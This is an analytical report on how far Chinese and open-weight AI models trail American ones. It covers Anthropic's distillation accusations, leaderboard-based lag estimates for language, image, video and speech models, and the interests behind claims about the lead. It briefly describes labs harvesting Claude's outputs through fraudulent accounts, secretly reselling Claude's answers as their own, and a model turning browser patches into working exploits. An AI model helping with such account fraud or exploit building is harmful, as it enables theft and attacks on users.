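In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) lists how many exchanges Anthropic traced to each lab. The token estimates below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch took from Nathan Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
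|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding, tool use |

Anthropic matched account data to internet addresses and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

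Anthropic measured how much text the labs collected, but it didn't publish a test of how much their models improved. The amounts alone are a poor guide to improvement, since DeepSeek had the best Chinese model on the ECI in December 2025 after collecting about a hundredth as many exchanges as MiniMax. Anthropic may have missed some traffic, and the labs may have used other companies' models too. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it argues that distillation undermines the export controls it supports.

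The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. China rejected the distillation claims and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

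Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that the timeline made no sense, joking that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia counted from July 1, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, which gave Moonshot 37 days. That is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but it may be enough for some post-training. DeepSeek's final training of R1, for example, would have taken less than a day on the chips it used for V3. Fable 5 therefore can't be the source of most of K3's abilities, though Moonshot could have used its answers to improve K3 late in training.

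Anthropic made further accusations in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation from a Fable or Mythos class model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported another claim, that Chinese labs had passed customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If that happened during a benchmark test, the result would partly measure Claude and make the follower look closer than it was. Evaluators can avoid this by running the published weights themselves.

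Nobody has properly measured how many months distillation cuts from the lag. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a threefold saving in compute shortens the lag by about four months and a fivefold saving by almost six. These figures convert Epoch's "several-fold" estimate into time, so they are at least as uncertain as that estimate. If the actual American lead is eight months, distillation would have to reduce the compute needed about seventeenfold for the lead to be 18 months without it, as some claim.

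A better measurement would compare two versions of a model, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. The crackdown on distillation in late 2026 could have been a natural experiment, but the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers at about the same time. If Chinese releases slow down, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

### When lower costs shorten the lag

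Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute. Each year, the leader's compute grows fivefold and both developers' methods become six times as efficient. The compute needed to match today's frontier falls sixfold over the year in every row of the table, but the lag shrinks in only two rows.

| What the follower does | Effective gap after a year | Lag now | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
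| Increases compute 5× | 10× | 8.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Increases compute 7.5× | 6.7× | 8.1 months | 6.7 months |
| Increases compute 2.5× | 20× | 8.1 months | 10.6 months |
| Increases compute 5× and starts distilling, saving 3× | 3.3× | 8.1 months | 4.2 months |

In the first row, the follower can match today's leader for far less money after a year, but by then the leader has used the same savings to build something better. Distillation helps the follower because the leader doesn't get the same saving. It shortens the lag once, to about four months, and the lag stays there unless the saving grows.

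Outspending the leaders would be difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

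Followers also gain when a leader uses its savings to lower prices instead of raising capability. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI did this with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which it built to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. Open-weight developers caught up with GPT-4 in the meantime.

For some purposes, the cost of a capability matters more than the lag. Closed models were still months ahead in hacking in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

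## Image, video and speech models

Chinese developers have trailed the American leaders in language models, apart from R1's brief near tie with o1, but they have done better in some other media. In May 2026, they had the two top-ranked text-to-video models on Arena, ahead of Google and OpenAI.

### How evaluators judge media

Unlike a mathematics problem, a request for a video of a dog running along a beach has no single correct answer, so evaluators mostly rely on ratings from blind votes, as Arena does for text. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* describes the evaluation of image models as still at an early stage.

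Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes several precautions against careless voting and the advantage a louder video might have. The company screens its evaluators, evens out the loudness of the videos, and accepts a vote only after each video has played for eight seconds. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards all votes from sessions that fail these checks. It also retires prompts that no longer separate the models. This keeps the ranking useful, but ratings from different versions of the test aren't comparable.

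Transcription, which turns speech into text, is the main exception. Each recording has a correct transcript, so evaluators can count mistakes:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes punctuation, capitalization and fillers such as "um" before counting errors, so a model doesn't lose points for its style.

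### Images

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, but at first gave access only to people from a waiting list. Four months later, in August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, but the model wasn't as good. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, has a rating of 455 against DALL·E 2's 542, which means voters would prefer DALL·E 2's image 62 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December, is about equal to DALL·E 2, with a rating of 548. The lag was therefore eight months if measured from OpenAI's announcement, or three months if measured from September, which Artificial Analysis uses as DALL·E 2's release month.

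The same list shows how long open-weight models took to match later closed ones.

| Closed model | Released | Rating | First open-weight model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Sep 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dec 2022 | 3 months |
| DALL·E 3 | Sep 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5, Feb 2024 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | Dec 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B, Feb 2025 | 14 months |
| Imagen 3 (second version) | Dec 2024 | 915 | HunyuanImage 3.0, Sep 2025 | 9 months |
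| GPT Image 1 | Apr 2025 | 1,010 | Ideogram 4.0, Jun 2026 | 14 months |

GPT Image 1 is the developers' version of the image generation that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. The 14-month lag behind it depends on a small difference in scores. FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs, scored 1,000 in November 2025. GPT Image 1's score has a margin of error of nine points, so a slightly looser rule for what counts as matching it would cut the lag to seven months.

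Closed rivals followed GPT-4o faster. Google's first Nano Banana model joined Arena's image rankings on August 26, 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). On Artificial Analysis's list, however, it scores 24 points below GPT Image 1. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 passed GPT Image 1 in September, after five months, and had the highest rating on the list until Google released Nano Banana Pro in November.

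OpenAI has since retaken the lead. It released GPT Image 2 in April 2026. GPT Image 2.5 followed in early September (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). Its stronger version, Sunburst, has a rating of 1,195 on Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, has 1,088, and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, has 1,035. Voters would choose Sunburst's image over Qwen-Image-2.1's about 72 percent of the time.

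Arena (2026) showed a similar order for artistic images in late November. The top eight models came from OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was ninth, 115 points behind Sunburst.

### Sora, Kling and the lead in video

OpenAI showed the first videos from its Sora model in February 2024. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, released a competing model called Kling in June, and OpenAI did not release Sora to customers until December. Kuaishou was four months behind OpenAI by announcement date but six months ahead by release date.

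Correcting for how long each developer held its model before release reconciles the two. OpenAI had Sora for at least ten months before releasing it in December, six months after Kuaishou released Kling. OpenAI's lead in development was therefore at least four months, minus however long Kuaishou had Kling before June. This assumes that the two models were equally good, which outsiders couldn't test at the time because only a small group had used the February version of Sora, and the December release was a new, faster version.

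Both early models are now far from the frontier. The original Sora ranks 48th of 51 on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard. The lead has moved between the two countries since then.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | American lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 12, 2025 | Google, 1,383 | Alibaba, 1,290 | 93 |
| Mar 6, 2026 | Google, 1,381 | Alibaba, 1,347 | 34 |
| May 12, 2026 | Google, 1,372 | ByteDance, 1,457 | −85 |
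| Dec 1, 2026 | Google, 1,541 | Kuaishou, 1,505 | 36 |

The first row comes from *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), which Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena. The other rows come from Arena's March, May and December leaderboards. A lead of 85 points means voters would have preferred ByteDance's video to Google's 62 percent of the time. American companies have seldom led Chinese companies by that much in text on Arena since early 2025.

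The Chinese lead in text-to-video lasted about two months. Artificial Analysis dates ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to March 2026 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash to May, and Arena now rates the Google model 31 points higher. Google must have had Omni Flash internally for some of that time, so the gap in development was even shorter.

ByteDance's position also depended on whether the ranking included sound. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which covered models up to May 2026, Seedance 2.0 tied with Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 at 1,211. In the ranking without sound, HappyHorse was 84 points ahead.

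In December, Google held the first three places on Arena's text-to-video board, and Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 was fourth. Chinese models don't have the price advantage in video that they have in text. The median video cost $0.70 with Google's leading model, $1.54 with Kling 4.0 and $2.31 with ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

Open-weight video models improved suddenly. In March 2026, the best model with an open license ranked 26th on Arena, 202 points behind the leader. MiniMax's H3, released in July, was 85 points behind in text-to-video by December. In image-to-video, where a model animates a picture the user supplies, it was third, 15 points behind. It ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which tests image-to-video with sound, though its lead over the next five models is within the margin of error. No open-weight language model has come that close to the top of a broad ranking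 in 2026.

### Speech

OpenAI published the weights of its transcription model Whisper in September 2022, so one of the strongest models in the field was open from the start. About a third of the open models that Srivastav and colleagues compare use Whisper's design for processing sound. Whisper Large v2, from December 2022, gets 4.1 percent of words wrong on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. GPT-4o Transcribe, a closed model that OpenAI released more than two years later, gets 4.0 percent wrong.

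Whether open models are still level depends on the recordings. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues found these error rates:

| Test | Best closed model | Best open model | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English recordings | Zoom Scribe v1, 5.47% | Cohere Transcribe, 5.42% | 7.44% |
| Longer English recordings | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 7.32% | Cohere Transcribe, 9.73% | 11.2% |
| Five other European languages | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 2.67% | Voxtral Small, 3.70% | 4.81% |

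The open model leads on short recordings by one word in 2,000. Open models also had more chances to come first by luck, because they made up 74 of the 86 systems. On the other two tests, the best open model made 33 to 39 percent more errors than the best closed one.

Cohere's model did much worse on Artificial Analysis's index, which includes long recordings and gives half its weight to Artificial Analysis's own dataset. The model got 4.6 percent of words wrong, twice as many as ElevenLabs Scribe v2, although it had beaten Scribe v2 on short English recordings. Error rates also varied with the company running the model, from 4.1 to 10.1 percent for Whisper Large v3.

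Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview had the lowest error rate on the index in late 2026, at 1.7 percent. ElevenLabs followed with 1.9 percent, and Microsoft and China Telecom with 2.0 percent each. The lag can't be calculated without release dates for these models, but Chinese developers are clearly at the frontier.

Chinese developers are also near the top in speech generation, which turns text into a spoken voice. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, listeners choose which of two voices sounds more natural. Alibaba took first place for the first time in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). By July, Simba 3.2, from the American company Speechify, had 1,229 points and Alibaba's newest model had 1,227, effectively a tie.

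The lag of open-weight speech models fell from 27 months to five within a month because the frontier had moved unevenly. In February 2026, a model from the Chinese company StepFun became the first open-weight model to match OpenAI's closed TTS-1 HD, which dates from November 2023 and has a rating of 1,102. A month later, Fish Audio S2 Pro reached 1,123, a level closed models had first passed in October 2025. The frontier had risen by only seven points in the 16 months after TTS-1 HD, so a model slightly worse than OpenAI's could be years behind.

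### Current lags and possible causes

Each lag in the table runs from the release of the first model that scored at least as high as the follower to the follower's own release. The table compares Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones from any country.

| Medium | Leader | Best Chinese model | Lag | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Artificial Analysis) | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 8 months | Qwen-Image-2.1 | 10 months |
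| Text to video (Arena) | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Kling 4.0 | 6 months | MiniMax H3 | 4 months |
| Image to video (Arena) | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Kling 4.0 | at most 3 months | MiniMax H3 | none |
| Speech generation (Artificial Analysis) | Simba 3.2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | none | Fish Audio S2 Pro | 5 months |

Kling 4.0 is better than H3 at text-to-video but has a longer lag. Kling 4.0 came out in November and scored six points below the Google model from May. H3 came out in July and matched closed models from March. With ratings this close, a difference of a few points can change the measured lag by months. Even so, the lags for image models look similar to those for language models, while the lags for image-to-video and speech are mostly shorter.

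Smaller training runs could explain the short lags in speech, because a shortage of chips matters little for models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Kokoro, an open-weight voice model with a rating of 1,055, has 82 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In Srivastav and colleagues' short English tests, IBM's transcription model with 1 billion parameters beat its older one with 8 billion.

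The explanation works less well for images, where followers are further behind, possibly because the leading image models are no longer small. Google's Nano Banana models are versions of Gemini, and OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, so a follower may need a strong language model to match them. Neither company publishes these models' training compute, so this is a guess.

Access to video may be another advantage, but owning a video platform is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong video model. ByteDance owns TikTok, Kuaishou runs its own video app and Google owns YouTube, and all three are near the top in video. MiniMax has the best open-weight video model without owning a large video platform. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, but its Muse Video is only ninth on Arena's text-to-video board.

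Safety testing and copyright concerns can delay a release, and OpenAI gave Sora to safety testers before releasing it. The need for a faster, cheaper version may also have delayed it, and the dates alone don't show how much each cause contributed. Chinese developers also have delays. When Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 led Artificial Analysis's ranking in the spring of 2026, neither was available to developers through an API, the usual way to build a model into other software.

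The priorities of American labs explain more. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes OpenAI as retreating from video while ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut. In December, OpenAI's top video model on Arena was still Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, which ranked 14th. OpenAI leads in images, where it released two new generations of models in 2026. Anthropic competes for first place in language models but has no model in any of these image, video or speech rankings.

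In nine months, Microsoft cut its lag in image generation by 19 months, which shows how quickly a company can catch up when it commits to a medium. Its first image model, from November 2025, has a rating of 864 on Artificial Analysis, a level Midjourney had passed 23 months earlier. In August 2026, it released MAI-Image-2.6, which was rated 1,148 and was four months behind GPT Image 2. Microsoft AI announced in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) that the model was second on Arena's overall image ranking. Most Chinese developers have far less computing power than Microsoft, so they might not be able to catch up as quickly.

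## Lead times claimed by executives and officials

Executives and officials often say publicly how far China is behind the United States, usually without explaining how they measured the gap. Some well-known warnings give no figure, so they can't be compared with measured lead times. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes two of these. In 2021, a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans." In a January 2025 newspaper ad, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America had to win "the AI War."

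### Claims and measurements

In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese startup 01.AI, told Reuters that the gap between China and the US had narrowed to three months in some areas (*DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). According to The Standard, Lee had previously seen "a six to nine month gap and behind in everything." In June 2025, Alper reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks had put the gap at "maybe" three to six months (*China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, 2025).

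Two claims from January 2026 were vaguer. Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), told a Beijing summit that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Six days later, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said Chinese models were maybe "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*).

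In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated in April that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted the same month that China would replicate Mythos within 12 months. The evidence that he said this is weak, because it comes from an AI-written article, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Another Amodei quotation in the article appears on tokenfeed, which attributes it to the Financial Times, so the prediction may come from the same interview.

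In June, Elon Musk guessed that China would probably match Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long," Tom's Hardware reported. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who lead national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave estimates on a Stanford University podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind."

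The first four measurements in the table show how far the best Chinese model was behind Epoch AI's trend line on the day of the claim.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Measurement or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | 3 months behind in some areas | 4.3 months (ECI) |
| Jun 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3–6 months | 4.9 months (ECI) |
| Jan 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | gap may be widening | 8.2 months, up from 4.9 in June (ECI) |
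| Jan 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "a matter of months" | 8.4 months (ECI) |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek, on V4 | 3–6 months | 8 months (CAISI); 2.2 months (Artificial Analysis index) |
| Apr 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China matches Mythos within 12 months | comparable in hacking by November (AISI) |
| Jun 2026 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | China matches Fable 5 in early 2027 | Fable 5.1 matched in November (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) |
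| Jul 2026 | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | 6–9 months | 4.4–5.3 months for Kimi K3 (ECI); 6 months for GLM-5.2 (CAISI) |
| Jul 2026 | Sasha Baker, OpenAI | about 6 months | same as above |
| Aug 2026 | Ro Khanna, US Congress | potentially 3–6 months | same as above |

The claims about the current gap have held up fairly well. Even Lee's older estimate of six to nine months fits, since DeepSeek V3 was seven months behind the trend line in December 2024. Lee and Sacks couldn't have taken their numbers from the figures in the table, because those figures use scores from September 2026.

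A wide or vague claim is hard to get wrong. Measurements from May 2026 alone ranged from four to ten months, so almost any guess in that range had some support. Hassabis's claim of "months" would have fit nearly every estimate since 2023.

Tang's forecast has done better than Musk's so far, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1 on one general index by November. Musk could still be right about the ECI, on which Kimi models have looked weaker. Amodei gave 12 months as an upper limit, so an earlier match doesn't contradict his claim.

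### Anthropic's estimates of a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the current American lead as "at least several months" and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, policymakers leave the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly as they are now.

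In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, judged it unrealistic to expect the United States to hold a lead of more than "a year or two," according to Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*.

Anthropic's paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but it cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and both countries use equally good methods, an elevenfold gap amounts to a lead of 8.5 months. To fall 12 months behind, Chinese developers would also have to adopt new methods almost seven months late, and to fall 24 months behind, about two and a half years late.

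The lower end is therefore plausible, especially if compute grows more slowly. If the compute behind the best models grows only 1.6-fold a year, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, an elevenfold gap amounts to a lead of almost 13 months without any delay in methods. Anthropic bases the upper end on a feedback loop in which more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI models do more and more of the research. This loop could lengthen the lead, but the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

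Anthropic also wrote in the paper that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. Seven months later, its chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of gains in recent years. The two statements cover different periods, but the later one makes it less certain that a compute advantage would produce a two-year lead.

Chhabra made the second claim on the Stanford podcast, saying that without distillation, the American lead of six to nine months would be "closer to around 18 months." For that to be true, distillation would have to save Chinese developers nine to 12 months, about twice what Epoch AI's severalfold estimate implies. On that estimate, the lead without distillation would be about 10 to 15 months.

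Chhabra gave no calculation for the figure, and Anthropic's published data on distillation don't include one. Baker agreed that distillation gave them "a leg up" but thought they would have very capable models without it. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation altogether in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and said that companies in both countries commonly use distillation.

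### Whether interests predict the numbers

Anthropic wants tighter export controls on the chips its Chinese competitors can use. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided," according to Transformer. A short American lead helps Nvidia argue that the controls don't work. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* linked Sacks's estimate of three to six months to the views of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Anthropic can also use a short lead to argue that the controls have too many loopholes.

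Chhabra also has a personal stake in defending the controls, because he coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for competing with China in technology. He argued on the podcast that China might be in the lead without the controls.

Sacks has used opposite assessments of America's lead to argue for light regulation. In June 2025, he warned against heavy regulation because China was close, and he called it a "fallacy" that America's lead let the country do whatever it wanted, according to CIO Dive. On July 17, 2026, he called Kimi K3 "concerning" and wrote that regulation "is how you lose the AI race," as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. About a week later, he wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and he credited Trump's light regulation for that lead, according to InternetUA's *Паніка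 через Kimi має припинитися* (2026).

Others used Kimi K3 to support different causes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending on AI. Khanna gave the same range as Sacks had in 2025, but used it to argue that CAISI should study Chinese models' potential for propaganda and publish its results.

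A threatening rival can also help a company raise money. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Lee had an incentive to claim a small gap, because it makes a Chinese startup look like a better investment. His estimate of three months was the shortest in the table and slightly below the measured lag, but the difference is too small to show bias.

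Lead estimates are also a matter of prestige for governments. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was far behind, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thanked Trump for his AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. In July 2026, Lutnick cited the joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability as evidence that the United States was ahead.

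The clearest claims that went against the speaker's own interest came from Chinese developers. Tang had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong when he warned that the gap might be widening, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. At the same summit, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Both companies wanted more advanced chips, so a pessimistic assessment could also have helped them argue for getting them.

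DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, which is longer than its own test results suggested. On reasoning tests, V4 did better than GPT-5.2, which was four and a half months older, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4, which was seven weeks older. Matching models by score therefore gives a lag of between one and a half and four and a half months.

In this small sample, a speaker's interests predict their policy advice much better than the lead time they claim does. Interests may matter more for Anthropic's estimates of 18 months and of 12 to 24 months, which support policies Anthropic wants and which nobody can check against a benchmark.

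### The critics and what insiders know

Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win government contracts, avoid regulation or shape export controls. OpenAI's recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan, for instance, mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer also questions whether China is in the same race, since the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence and Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project.

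That is a reason to distrust the race narrative, but it doesn't show that any particular lead time is wrong. Chinese companies could be six months behind whether or not their government wants to be first. Transformer disclosed that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies it criticizes, so the article doesn't obviously serve its backers.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists seven assumptions in the May paper that he considers unfounded. One is that China would be better than the United States at putting equally good AI to use. But Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Ding also expects AI to take far longer to change militaries than the weeks Anthropic suggests, because electricity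 took decades.

If Ding is right, a 12-month lead matters much less than Anthropic thinks, even if the number is accurate. One reader objected that Ding didn't take seriously how quickly AI might improve, especially if it helps build its successors. In that case, a year could matter more than it did with electricity.

Ding compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma, partly because it rests on special knowledge that outsiders are supposed to trust. But company insiders do know things outsiders can't measure, such as how good their unreleased models are. This could explain why Chhabra's estimate was longer than most measurements. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Adding the 1.4 to 3.5 months between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its two releases gives 5.8 to 8.8 months, close to Chhabra's six to nine.

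The match may be a coincidence, since Chhabra didn't say whether he was counting internal models. The sum also leaves out any time Moonshot held Kimi K3 before release, which Anthropic can't see. Baker made a similar point about distillation, saying that each company can see only what happens on its own platform. An insider's estimate therefore deserves some weight, and more if the company publishes the dates or test results behind it.

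### What to ask about a claim

A claimed lead time means little unless the reader knows which ability it refers to. After Sacks's 2025 claim, the White House explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. DeepSeek's figure of three to six months referred to reasoning tests, but the Council on Foreign Relations and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* both presented it as the model's overall lag. ChinaTalk added that V4 felt further behind. The test Lutnick cited for Kimi K3 covered only hacking, where the model was unusually weak. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control over what code a target program ran in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

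Musk proposed revenue as a better test because usefulness "doesn't show up on leaderboards," according to Tech Buzz China Insider. But revenue also depends on price, so a cheap model can do a lot of useful work and earn little for its developer. The same article reported that the American company Coinbase had cut its AI spending by nearly half while using GLM-5.2 and Kimi.

Whether a claimed lead time is accurate depends on its date. An estimate of three to six months fit the ECI when Sacks gave it in June 2025, was too short by January 2026, and fit Kimi K3 by the time Khanna wrote in August. Chhabra said that Anthropic's view had been "pretty consistent" even as new Chinese models came out. An estimate that stays the same through several releases could reflect a steady gap, or nobody may have updated it.

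Claimed leads also differ in whether they are backward-looking or forward-looking. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wrote that American models were at least several months ahead, a backward-looking gap, while Amodei gave China up to 12 months to match Mythos, a forward-looking one. The claims could both be true because they measure different gaps.

A speaker may also be counting unreleased models. Sacks wrote in July that the American lead was even larger if models still inside the labs were included, but he didn't say how long it was with or without them. In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang feared a widening gap because American models were mostly "closed-source," which wouldn't prevent anyone from testing them. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* instead quoted him as saying that the United States had many models it had not released. If eWeek's translation is right,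 Tang was warning about a gap that public benchmarks can't measure.
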